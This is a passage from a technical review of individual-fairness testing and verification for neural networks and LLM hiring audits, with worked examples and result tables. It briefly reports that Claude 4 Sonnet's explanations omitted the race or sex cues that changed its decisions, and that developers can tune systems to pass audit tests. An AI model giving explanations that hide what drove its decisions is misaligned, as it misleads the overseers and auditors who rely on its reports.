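I&D, the seed-selection method that reduced ADF's lead over AEQUITAS in the previous section, also starts from real records. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* describes the procedure:

1. Copy the training data, change the protected attribute in every record and keep the labels. Train a second, "chiral" (mirror-image) model on the copy.
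2. Run both models on every real record. Where they disagree, run the discrimination check on the original model.
3. For each discriminatory record, compute SHAP values, which estimate how much each attribute contributed to the prediction.
4. Sort the records into clusters with similar SHAP values and take seeds from each cluster in turn.

If the original model favours men, the second model tends to favour women, so a disagreement between them is a good sign of discrimination. But the method has to run the original model on every record anyway. If the protected attribute has two values, one more query per record would find all the discriminatory records without a second model.

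Steps 3 and 4 are the more useful idea. I&D groups people for whom the model made its decision in a similar way, rather than people with similar attributes, as ordinary clustering does. Adding these steps left between 11.1% and 45.3% fewer discriminatory inputs after retraining, depending on the search method, which supports the view that a more varied set of inputs helps repair the model.

The headline result, that retraining on I&D's inputs leaves 29% fewer discriminatory inputs than retraining on those from the usual seeds, is weaker evidence because the test set pooled the inputs found with both kinds of seed. For AEQUITAS, I&D supplied about 97% of the pool, so the network retrained on I&D's inputs had apparently been trained on almost the entire test set.

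### Attributes that change together

Du and Chen's CausalFT (October 2025) tries to use the links between attributes by finding which attribute the protected one influences most. For race in the law-school data, this was the admission test score, with an estimated causal effect of 4.75, compared with 2.29 for the next attribute.

The search can pair inputs that differ in both attributes, but this looser rule does not inflate the published success rates. At the end, CausalFT looks for a real test record that differs from the generated input only in the protected attribute and gets a different decision. If there is none, the input counts as a failure. Taken literally, this final check means every successful input is a real record with its protected attribute changed. A tester could list all such inputs by checking every real record.

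The gains were mostly modest. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, CausalFT raised NeuronFair's success rate from 32.5% to 36.1% on one network but lowered ExpGA's from 26.7% to 24.9%. The total of 1,209 improvements in 1,296 cases includes separate results for three measures, two of which are gaps between groups.

*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) changes the check itself. When its tool, REMI, changes a protected attribute, it can also update the attributes that depend on it. For example, when it changes a person's sex from male to female, it can also change "husband" to "wife".

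One of their examples is a hiring program that uses only college rank and years of experience. It hires anyone whose college ranks in the top five, or whose score, years of experience minus college rank, is above −5. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group makes an applicant's college rank five places worse. An applicant outside that group with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16th scores −3 and is hired. If the same applicant belonged to the group, their college would rank 21st, their score would be −8, and the program would reject them.

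The standard check finds no discriminatory inputs here, because the program never receives ethnicity. REMI's check finds 2,250 among 30,000 simulated applicants. It can detect discrimination through a proxy, but only if the tester knows how the attributes depend on each other. The simulation specifies these dependencies exactly. For real applicants, the tester has to estimate them, and a wrong estimate can lead to false reports of discrimination or hide real cases.

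### Finding the worst cases and the rules behind them

Some recent work looks for the most severe cases instead of the largest number. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, use a severity measure like the one in DICE. They divide the model's scores into bands five percentage points wide and call an applicant "k-discriminant" if the scores of all the applicant's protected variants fall into k bands.

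HyFair uses a solver to find a first case and then a randomised search to look for more severe ones. On one Adult network, it found an average of 2,245 cases per run, but only about four reached the maximum of 19 bands.

The count and the severity can also move in opposite directions, so the count alone can make a repair look more successful than it was. After Akash and colleagues retrained one Bank Marketing network on discriminatory inputs, the number of cases fell from 1,608 to 264, but the worst case rose from six bands to nine.

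REMI looks for the conditions under which discrimination occurs. It labels each pair of variants as fair or unfair and trains a decision tree to separate the two. Each path to an unfair leaf becomes a rule. In the hiring example, 97 rules covered 98% of the 2,250 cases. One of them covered 301 cases, and a developer can learn far more from it than from a list of those cases. It describes applicants with mid-ranked colleges and about 12 to 15 years of experience, for whom a change of ethnicity worsens the college rank enough to change the decision.

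The rules can also act as guardrails. When an applicant matches a rule, the system withholds its decision and passes the case to a person. In the hiring example, this reduced discriminatory cases from 2,250 to two. On neural networks, Akash and colleagues report that guardrails cut discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70%, more than repairs based on retraining. Part of this gain comes from making fewer automatic decisions, so its value depends on how many fair cases the rules also block and whether the human reviewers discriminate less than the system.

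### What large counts are good for

If changing only an applicant's sex changes the decision, the network uses sex, even if the input is unnatural and no such applicant exists. One such case is enough to show that the network breaks a rule against any use of sex. It doesn't show that any real applicant would be harmed, because the network could use sex only for combinations of attributes that never occur.

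Naturalness also measures similarity to past data, so members of small minorities and new kinds of applicant can score as unnatural. A generator trained on past records may rarely produce inputs resembling them. A bank that tested only with highly natural inputs could miss discrimination against these groups.

Unnatural inputs can also help repair a network. AEQUITAS's inputs had an average naturalness of 58% in Xiao and colleagues' tests, but retraining on them removed most of the discrimination in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

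Having many discriminatory inputs also helps when the goal is to learn rules from them. For neural networks, REMI merges the discriminatory inputs that Themis, ExpGA and LIMI find and trains its decision tree on the combined set. Near-copies add little as separate tests, but training on them can help the tree fit the boundary of a discriminatory region.

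## Can access to the weights prove that no discriminatory input exists?

In principle it can, but for networks trained in the ordinary way, the attempt usually turns up a discriminatory input instead of a proof. With the weights, a tester can reason about a whole region of the input space at once, while a search covers only the inputs it tries. PyCT, a tool tested in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, checked 1,500 inputs to a credit network with ten hidden neurons in 14.5 hours and found no discrimination. In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) had already divided the same network's input space into 201 blocks and examined all of them in about three minutes. Two blocks contained discriminatory inputs, and the other 199 had none.

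### Two copies of one network

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, give an example small enough to verify by hand. A hiring network takes an interview score x from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex s (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and years of experience y from 0 to 5. It computes

h₁ = max(0, 2x + 0.5s + 1.2y)

h₂ = max(0, −0.2x + 0.7s + 0.4y)

output = 0.2h₁ − h₂

and hires anyone whose output is above 0. The function max(0, ·) is called a ReLU. A neuron is "on" when its weighted sum is positive and "off" otherwise.

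A verifier makes two copies of the network. Both receive the same x and y, but s is 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. A constraint solver then looks for values of x and y that put one output above 0 and the other at or below it. Any such values describe a discriminatory input, and if the solver shows that there are none, the network has no such inputs.

The difficulty is that each neuron can be on or off, and the formulas differ in each case. Here h₁ is always on. When h₂ is on in both copies, the outputs are

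woman: 0.6x − 0.16y

man: 0.6x − 0.16y − 0.6

The network therefore hires the woman and rejects the man whenever 0.6x − 0.16y is above 0 and at most 0.6. With x = 1 and y = 3, the expression equals 0.12, so the solver has found a discriminatory input. Checking all 30 combinations of x and y gives six discriminatory inputs.

In the worst case, n neurons produce 2ⁿ cases. The two copies of a 50-neuron network have 100 neurons in total, which can produce about 10³⁰ cases.

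### Bounds instead of cases

A verifier can avoid most of these cases by calculating a range for the output. For women with an interview score of 4 or 5, h₁ lies between 8 and 16 and h₂ between 0 and 1.2, so the output lies between 0.4 and 3.2 and the network hires them all. For men with the same scores, h₁ lies between 8.5 and 16.5 and h₂ between 0 and 1.9, so the output lies between −0.2 and 3.3. The network hires all these men too, but this range is too wide to prove it.

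The lower bound of −0.2 is too pessimistic because it assumes an impossible applicant, with both the lowest h₁, which requires no experience, and the highest h₂, which requires five years. Ma and colleagues explain that interval bounds are often loose for this reason. FairQuant keeps x and y as symbols throughout the network, so some of their effects cancel, and substitutes numbers only at the end. Its lower bound for the men is 1.0, which proves that all 12 combinations with x = 4 or 5 are fair.

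### Fairify removes neurons before it calls the solver

Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons. When they gave the two-copy problem directly to a solver with a 30-hour limit, it settled only one. Fairify makes the problem smaller first:

1. Divide the input space into blocks by cutting wide attributes into shorter ranges. This gave 201 blocks for German Credit, 510 for Bank Marketing and 16,000 for the census data.
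2. Within a block, calculate bounds for each hidden neuron and remove those that are always off.
3. Where the bounds are too loose, have the solver check whether that one neuron is always off.
4. Give the solver two copies of the reduced network and up to 100 seconds.
5. If it doesn't finish, remove more neurons that stayed off in 1,000 simulated runs, and try again.

Some input outside the simulation might turn on a neuron that step 5 removed, so any proof after this step applies only to the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the reduced network in place of the original. One of the 201 blocks in the credit network needed step 5.

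Within 30 minutes per network, Fairify settled 19 of the 25, each by finding a discriminatory input. With an hour and smaller blocks, it settled three of the other six in the same way. It didn't certify any network as a whole. In the first experiment, it examined fewer than 5% of the blocks on the census networks, so the verdict "unfair" came with almost no information about the rest of the input space.

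The solver can also return odd inputs. In one census block, Fairify removed 86% of the neurons and in 21 seconds found a discriminatory pair, two 89-year-olds who each worked 59 hours a week.

### FairQuant measures how much it can certify

FairQuant starts with the whole input space as one block. A block is fair if the bounds put both copies on the same side of the cut-off, and unfair if they put them on opposite sides. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the block along the attribute that could change the output most, judged by its gradient multiplied by its range, and checks each part.

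In the hiring example, the first cut certifies the 40% of combinations with x = 4 or 5 as fair, and the second certifies another 20% with x = 3. The true share of fair combinations is 80%, so the certified 60% is a lower limit, and further cuts would raise it.

Kim and colleagues compared the two tools on Fairify's 25 networks and on seven COMPAS networks with 24 to 10,000 hidden neurons. These six show the range of results:

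| Network and protected attribute | Hidden neurons | Fairify: certified fair | Fairify: time | FairQuant: certified fair | FairQuant: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (GC-4), age | 10 | 99.0% | 4 min | 99.7% | 0.3 s |
| German Credit (GC-3), age | 9 | 3.0% | 8 min | 58.4% | 7 s |
| Bank Marketing (BM-5), age | 32 | 77.3% | 23 min | 96.3% | 1 s |
| Adult (AC-2), sex | 100 | 0.01% | 31 min | 79.9% | 30 s |
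| Adult (AC-5), sex | 128 | 0% | 33 min | 19.1% | 4 min |
| COMPAS (compas-7), race | 10,000 | 0% | out of memory | 97.6% | 101 s |

FairQuant found discriminatory inputs in all 32 networks, so none of them could have received a certificate for the whole input space.

The number of neurons doesn't predict the result well. GC-3 has nine hidden neurons, but its input space contains 435 trillion possible inputs. FairQuant stops after at most 20 cuts, when an average block still contains about 400 million inputs. It can stop after 15 cuts if a random sample from the block includes a discriminatory input, and it then counts the whole block as undecided.

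The COMPAS result is less impressive than the 10,000 neurons suggest, because the input space is small. In Kim and colleagues' figures, each discriminatory input accounts for 0.16% of that space, which implies only about 624 combinations of the non-protected attributes. A black-box tester could also get a complete proof, without the weights, by using about 1,250 queries to run the network on every combination with both values of the protected attribute.

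### Concolic testing follows one run at a time

PyCT uses concolic testing, a form of symbolic execution (the technique that SG adapted), with neurons in place of a program's branches. It runs the network on an input and records the condition that turned each neuron on or off. It then reverses one condition, keeps the earlier ones, and uses a solver to find a new value for the protected attribute. If that value doesn't change the label, PyCT adds the new run's conditions to its queue and continues.

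In one example, the protected attribute is x = 0 and the other attribute is 5. A neuron computes x − 5, which is negative, so the neuron is off. Reversing this condition requires x − 5 > 0, and the solver returns x = 6, which changes the label. PyCT takes such conditions directly from the network, whereas SG had to take them from a decision tree that imitated the model.

PyCT found discriminatory inputs in 23 of Fairify's 25 networks, compared with 19 for Fairify, but the time limits were unequal. Fairify had 30 minutes per network, while PyCT took ten hours to succeed on one Bank Marketing network. PyCT's search probably didn't need a solver, because it changes only the protected attribute, and an ordinary discrimination check can do the same by trying each permitted value. For the 1,500 inputs to the credit network, with sex protected, that would have taken 3,000 queries, whereas PyCT ran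 for 14.5 hours.

The solver is more useful in PyFair, an extension that joins two copies of the network and lets the non-protected attributes vary as well. If PyFair explores every combination of conditions without finding a change of label, it proves that no discriminatory input exists. The team tested this on five credit networks that they had made fair by setting all the weights from age to zero, so inspecting the weights was enough to see that the networks ignored age. PyFair verified the network with ten hidden neurons in 40 seconds and the one with nine in 1,798 seconds, just under the 1,800-second limit. It didn't finish on the other three, which had 50 to 124 hidden neurons.

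### What a clean random sample can guarantee

A black-box tester can't usually rule out discriminatory inputs, but random sampling can limit how common they are. If a share p of inputs is discriminatory, the chance that n independent draws all pass the discrimination check is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 draws without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of inputs are discriminatory. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

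The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the size of the network. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method on an object detector because exact analysis can be intractable for large networks. With 9,230 samples, it obtains bounds that hold for at least 99.9% of new inputs from the same distribution, with 99.9% confidence. By the formula above, about 6,900 draws with no discrimination found would support an equally strong statement about fairness.

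Rare discriminatory inputs can still remain. The census data allow 4.81 billion inputs, and 0.1% of that is 4.8 million. Lowering the limit to a single input would take about 14 billion draws, three times the number of possible inputs.

The limit also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Testing real records reveals little about combinations that are rare among them, and testing a uniform sample can miss discrimination concentrated among real people. The draws must also be independent, so 3,000 failed steps of a directed search such as ADF don't justify the same conclusion.

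In the concolic experiments, 100 rounds of testing 100 random records found no discrimination in four Bank Marketing networks, but PyCT, Fairify and FairQuant each found discriminatory inputs in all four. The rarity of these inputs may not be the only reason sampling missed them, because it tried just one randomly chosen alternative age per record.

Sampling and verification work well together. On one Bank Marketing network, FairQuant certified 94.2% of the input space and left 5.8% undecided. If 3,000 uniform draws from the undecided part all passed, the upper limit on the discriminatory share of the whole space would fall from 0.1% to about 0.006%. If some failed, the draws would still give an estimate of how much of the undecided part was discriminatory. FairQuant's bounds alone often leave a wide range of possible values. For AC-5, its results are consistent with any share of discriminatory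 inputs from just above 0% to 81%.

### What a certificate leaves out

All these verifiers need the full weights, so an outside auditor who can only send queries can't use them. The certificate covers only the inputs that the tester encoded. Biswas and Rajan take the range of each attribute from the training data, such as 1 to 100 working hours a week, so their proofs don't cover an applicant outside those ranges.

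Rounding can also change a network's decision. In the hiring network, a man with x = 1 and y = 0 has an output of exactly 0, so the network rejects him and hires the equivalent woman. But in standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.7 − 0.2 comes out slightly below 0.5, so his output is slightly above 0 and the program hires him. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* warns that a proof about the mathematical network doesn't automatically apply to the software that runs it.

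Reported certificates can also be wrong. HyFair, which Akash and colleagues built to find discrimination clusters, also encodes two copies of the network, but treats each neuron's state as a yes-or-no variable in an optimisation problem. It found more discriminatory inputs than Fairify on 17 of 20 networks. Akash and colleagues report certifying two Bank Marketing networks as fair, yet Fairify found discriminatory inputs in both in the same experiment. HyFair tolerates score differences of up to five percentage points, so it could miss a smaller difference that changes the label. This can't fully explain the result for the second network, where Fairify's worst cases spread over about five bands of five points each. Perhaps the solver reached its 100-second limit without an answer and the team counted this as a proof.

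### Newer verifiers still use small networks for fairness

The newest fairness results come from networks no larger than Fairify's. Tumlin and colleagues tested NNV3 on two Adult networks, one with 24 hidden neurons and one with 50. When only the protected attribute could change, NNV3 certified 87% to 89% of the sampled people, taking about 0.75 seconds each. For a binary attribute, two queries would check this faster. The weights become useful when other attributes can also vary slightly, because there are then too many variants to check one by one. At the widest variation tested, NNV3 took 99 seconds per person on the larger network and certified only 27% of the sample.

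Progress on other verification problems doesn't transfer easily to fairness. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the most widely studied property is local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input don't change its label. Proving it requires one copy of the network and a small region of inputs, while a fairness proof needs two copies and the whole input space. Ma and colleagues' repair method, ProF, also gives a local guarantee. It proves that the repaired network is fair for the variants of each input used in the repair, but they only measured the improvement on other inputs.

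*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts training from networks designed to be fair. Fairify certified these initial networks over the entire input space on every dataset. For the trained networks, the paper reports fairness measured on test inputs.

Another is to track the difference between the two copies directly, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) does for a related property. In the hiring network, the man's output is exactly 0.6 below the woman's whenever h₂ is on in both copies. A verifier can preserve this relationship by carrying the difference through each layer, but not by computing a separate range for each copy.

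Some recent work also weakens the property. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) requires two variants to receive the same label only if the network is confident about one of them. This makes a proof over the whole input space easier, but a network that passes can still have discriminatory inputs. In the loan model from the first section, all seven discriminatory applicants are so close to the cut-off that the model is never more than 65% confident in its decision, so it would pass with a confidence threshold of 70%.

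## Do the findings carry over to images, text and large language models?

The findings carry over only partly. Gradients also help testers find discriminatory inputs among photographs and online comments, but it is less certain that those inputs show discrimination. In a table, a tester can change the column for sex and leave the rest alone, but a photograph has no such column, and a sentence may mention a person's group in several ways. With large language models, researchers have mostly found bias through black-box tests, and have used hidden-layer activations to repair it.

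### Changing the sex of a face

Zheng and colleagues tried NeuronFair on face detectors, which decide whether a picture contains a face. They built one dataset from CelebA and a smaller one from LFW, two public collections of faces, and added an equal number of other pictures to each. A picture has 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, so the detector receives 12,288 numbers, and none of them stands for sex. The method therefore has to construct the change:

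1. Keep the detector's early layers, which pick out visual features, and train new layers on top of them to classify the person's sex.
2. Use FGSM, the attack that inspired ADF, to find a small change to the pixels that makes this classifier predict the other sex.
3. Search for a further change to the picture, so that the detector gives different answers with and without the change from step 2.

NeuronFair guides the third step with its biased neurons. These are the numbers of discriminatory inputs that each method found in its global phase:

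| Faces and protected attribute | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, sex | 1,087 | 2,895 | 10,578 |
| CelebA, race | 11,908 | 25,180 | 51,529 |
| LFW, sex | 1,204 | 1,105 | 3,950 |
| LFW, race | 2,269 | 5,304 | 5,457 |

NeuronFair's lead over EIDIG ranges from 3% to more than threefold. Image networks have many more layers than the tabular ones, so gradients from the output may well vanish more often. NeuronFair's search rule also differs, using only the signs of its gradient on tabular data but both the signs and the sizes on images. If Zheng and colleagues made the same change to ADF and EIDIG, small gradients would have made those two searches move very little.

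A bigger doubt is whether the pairs differ in sex. People can barely see the changes that FGSM makes, so a photograph of a man probably still shows a man afterwards. If the detector misses his face, it may be sensitive to noise rather than to sex. The sex classifier also shares its early layers with the detector, so noise that disturbs those layers can easily affect both. Adding random noise of the same size would show how often the detector's output changes for reasons unrelated to sex.

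The CelebA sex classifier is only 92.8% accurate even on unaltered images. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that changing one attribute may change another, though they expect the effect to be too slight to matter.

They then retrained the detectors on the inputs each method had found. Activation area, which NeuronFair uses to measure discrimination, fell by an average of 54% with NeuronFair's inputs, 11% with EIDIG's and 8% with ADF's. But NeuronFair supplied more inputs. Activation area also measures the same activation differences that NeuronFair's search is meant to target, so an independent measure might show a smaller advantage.

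A black-box tester can make more convincing pairs with a generative network that produces two versions of a face. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 100 fairness-testing papers, describe this as the usual approach for image systems. The two versions can differ visibly in sex or skin tone, but the generator may also change the hair or lighting.

### Swapping identity words in comments

Zhang and colleagues extended ADF to networks that label online comments as toxic or not. They listed identity words by hand for country, ethnicity, race and religion. The discrimination check replaces an identity word with each of the other words on its list in turn. The country list has 160 entries, so one check can take 159 extra queries.

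Gradients are harder to use on words than on numbers. These networks first convert each word into a list of 50 numbers, its embedding, and the gradient gives the direction in which to change them. But a small step in that direction usually produces numbers that match no word. ADF therefore picks the word for which the gradients of the two variants differ most, looks up its ten nearest neighbours in a table of similar words, and chooses the one whose direction best matches the gradient. In the local phase, it picks words with little influence and replaces them with random neighbours.

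ADF found 2.68 times as many discriminatory comments as a search that chose both words and replacements at random. Most of this gain came from the global phase. In one of the 16 cases, where country names were protected, 31 of 1,000 Wikipedia comments were already discriminatory. The global phase added 29 more in the random search and 131 in ADF, so the local phase had 60 starting points in the random search and 162 in ADF. Across all 16 cases, the published counts imply that ADF had 2.4 times as many starting points on average, but found only about 12% more discriminatory comments around each.

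On text, the evidence that gradients help is strongest in the global phase, whereas on tabular data it was strongest in the local phase. The text comparison is also better controlled, because both searches changed the same comments. Random choices already work well in the local phase, because replacing an unimportant word with a similar one rarely changes the label. Of the distinct comments they produced there, 83% were discriminatory.

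The replacements can be strange. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a comment complains about a list of racist terms "related to Jews and African Americans", and ethnicity is the protected attribute. ADF treats "Jews" as an ordinary word and replaces it with "Gypsies". The other candidates included "Nazis" and "Germans", because embeddings place words close together when they appear in similar contexts, even if their meanings differ. The final pair still meets the definition because its two comments differ only in the protected word, but neither is the comment somebody wrote, since the search also replaced the name of a second ethnic group.

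It isn't always clear that the label should stay the same, either. A statement can be a fact about one country and an insult to another, so a tester who swaps country names automatically would count a correct change of label as discrimination.

### When neighbours carry the attribute

Graph neural networks pose a different problem because they compute the features of each person or company partly from those of its neighbours in a network of connections. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* points out that people with the same protected attribute tend to cluster. If a lender's graph connects a woman mostly to other women, the model may still infer her sex from her neighbours after her recorded sex is changed. The discrimination check could then pass even though the model treats her differently because she is a woman.

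The paper is a research plan with no test results yet. It proposes adapting gradient-guided searches to preserve each person's number of connections and the make-up of their neighbourhood. Good test data are also scarce. Researchers often turn a table such as German Credit into a graph by linking similar clients, so the links add little information to the table.

### Testing language models by changing names

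Most tests of language models for hiring bias put a résumé into a prompt, change the candidate's name and compare the answers. They copy a field experiment that Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recounts that employers in that experiment called back 50% more often when an otherwise identical résumé had a white-sounding name rather than a Black-sounding one.

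In the largest recent test, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 paired job postings on each of 14 models to test for racial bias, and 48,048 on each of 13 models to test for gender bias. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to the current generation. Only one model favoured white-coded names, and it also favoured male-coded names. Models that favoured Black-coded names tended to favour female-coded names too. Gao and colleagues describe the results as a reversal in the direction of bias across model generations.

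A 2024 audit that *Linguistic Triggers* cites found almost the opposite, with white-associated names winning 85% of comparisons. The two results don't strictly conflict, because that audit tested systems that retrieve résumés by comparing embeddings, but they show that an audit of one system reveals little about another.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the wording. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a widespread tendency among LLMs to score women higher, but also a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements when it screened résumés. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models three questions about identical résumés and concluded that measuring bias requires many kinds of question.

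Such tests mostly report average gaps between groups, which can hide individual cases. *GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) comes closer to searching for those cases. It starts from 15 sentence templates and varies attributes such as ethnicity, religion and income to produce 37,000 prompts; the study used 7,000 of them. The tool then changes or removes an identity term in each prompt and reports a fault if the tone of the model's answer changes. The fault detection rate was 0.73 on GPT-4 and 0.69 on LLaMA 3, compared with 0.54 and 0.51 for prompts taken directly from templates.

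These rates probably overstate the discrimination. In one example, a female "beginner" engineer in "severe financial hardship" becomes a male "senior" engineer in "financial hardship". A good adviser might well use a different tone for these two people even if they were the same sex. Srinivasan and Abdel also collected only one answer per prompt, at a setting that normally makes answers vary, although they describe the decoding as deterministic. If the answers did vary, some changes of tone were due to chance, and sending each prompt twice would have shown how many.

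### Finding bias from outside, repairing it from inside

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used both black-box and white-box access. They began with black-box tests on pairs of résumés that differed in race or sex. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In simple prompts, these instructions seemed to work, and the gap in interview rates was below two percentage points in all four models with publicly available weights.

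The gaps returned when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers pages, the gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking those models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but it came back with an added instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. All the gaps favoured Black and female candidates, and they persisted after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's text.

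The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. An ordinary discrimination check found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, but its explanations never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the open-weight models. The edit relies on the idea that a model represents race or sex roughly as a direction in its activations:

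1. Run the model on short artificial cases that differ in race or sex, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, rescale the result so that highly variable activations don't dominate, and give it length 1. Call this direction u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. Whenever the model runs, replace each activation vector v with v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u, where ⟨v, u⟩ is the distance of v along u.

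Suppose u = (0.8, 0.6), and the two groups' averages lie at 3 and 1 along it, so b = 2. A candidate with activations v = (3, 1) lies at 3. The edit subtracts u once and gives (2.2, 0.4), which lies at 2. It would move a candidate who lies at 1 up to 2. Both candidates would then have the same position along u, and the parts of their activations at right angles to u would be unchanged.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. Most models lost little accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Setting the distance along u to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

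### What the activations added

Karvonen and Marks found the bias by changing inputs and comparing decisions, which didn't require access to the activations. Earlier tests had missed it because their prompts were too simple. Karvonen and Marks used the activations to repair the model, and the repair kept working when the prompt changed, while the written instructions did not.

In one test, the team removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. A black-box tester can't easily tell whether a model is responding to race or to something else about a college. But the team had derived the race direction from separate artificial cases unrelated to these colleges, and removing it greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that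 the models were inferring race from the colleges.

If names are the only concern, an employer can simply delete them before giving the résumé to the model. The edit is more useful for clues that an employer can't delete without losing relevant information. It isn't clear how many discriminatory inputs remained after the edit, because the main results are gaps between groups, in which opposite errors could cancel out.

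Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to erase race from two smaller models, which removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the prompt template changed. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) looks for a direction that represents expertise by comparing activations for résumés that are relevant and irrelevant to a job. Pushing activations along this direction noticeably changed hiring decisions in every model tested. A developer could check whether equally qualified groups fall at different points along it. But if a model's representations of competence and race overlap, it may be difficult to remove the bias without making the model worse at assessing competence.

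None of these studies compares a gradient-guided search with a black-box search on the same language model, so the tabular results on which kind finds more discriminatory inputs remain untested on language models.

### Who gets which access

Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open-weight models and had to test the commercial ones from outside, as most auditors do. A service may also hide its output probabilities, which leaves the tester with the label-only problem. If the answers vary from run to run, the tester can estimate a probability by repeating the prompt, but needs about 100 repeats to get within ten percentage points.

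*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access. Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and they can't distinguish a model's own behaviour from the effects of the filters around it. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them. White-box access lets auditors use stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings and retrain it to reveal hidden behaviour.

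Their categories are stricter than those in the fairness-testing literature. They count output probabilities as "grey-box" access, so MAFT and GRFT, which use those probabilities, would not be black-box methods. BREAM would be, because it needs only labels.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such an audit works on any kind of model, is less risky for the owner than handing over the weights, and tests how the system behaves in practice. The two positions are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The hiring experiments support both. Black-box tests found the bias once the prompts were realistic, and access to the weights would not have made them realistic. But an auditor without the weights could not have run the experiment that linked the college effect to race.

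Model owners often refuse to release weights because others could copy them. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they like through an interface or in a secure room but can't copy the parameters. Every gradient and activation method described so far could work this way. But as of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading private model that went beyond black-box access and limited documentation.

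In Chen and colleagues' survey, 53% of the papers use black-box testing and 47% use white-box testing. The survey counts a method as white-box if it needs either the model's internals or its training data, so the 47% includes methods that don't use gradients or neurons. Tabular data appear in 55% of the papers, and text and images in 24% each. In software engineering venues, where many of the search methods were published, the share for tabular data is 79%.

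Inside companies, access may not be the main obstacle. In *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people at a South American software company in mid-2024. The interviewees' projects included face recognition, sign-language translation and language models for education. They mostly improvised their bias tests, trying people with different skin tones, altering shirts and hand positions in images, and generating synthetic data for groups with few examples. They rarely used tools published by researchers.

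The interviewees blamed poor data, short deadlines, a lack of suitable tools and metrics, gaps in their own knowledge, and models whose behaviour they couldn't explain. One company can't represent the whole industry. But some of these teams trained their own models and could presumably have computed gradients or read activations, given time and an easy-to-use tool.
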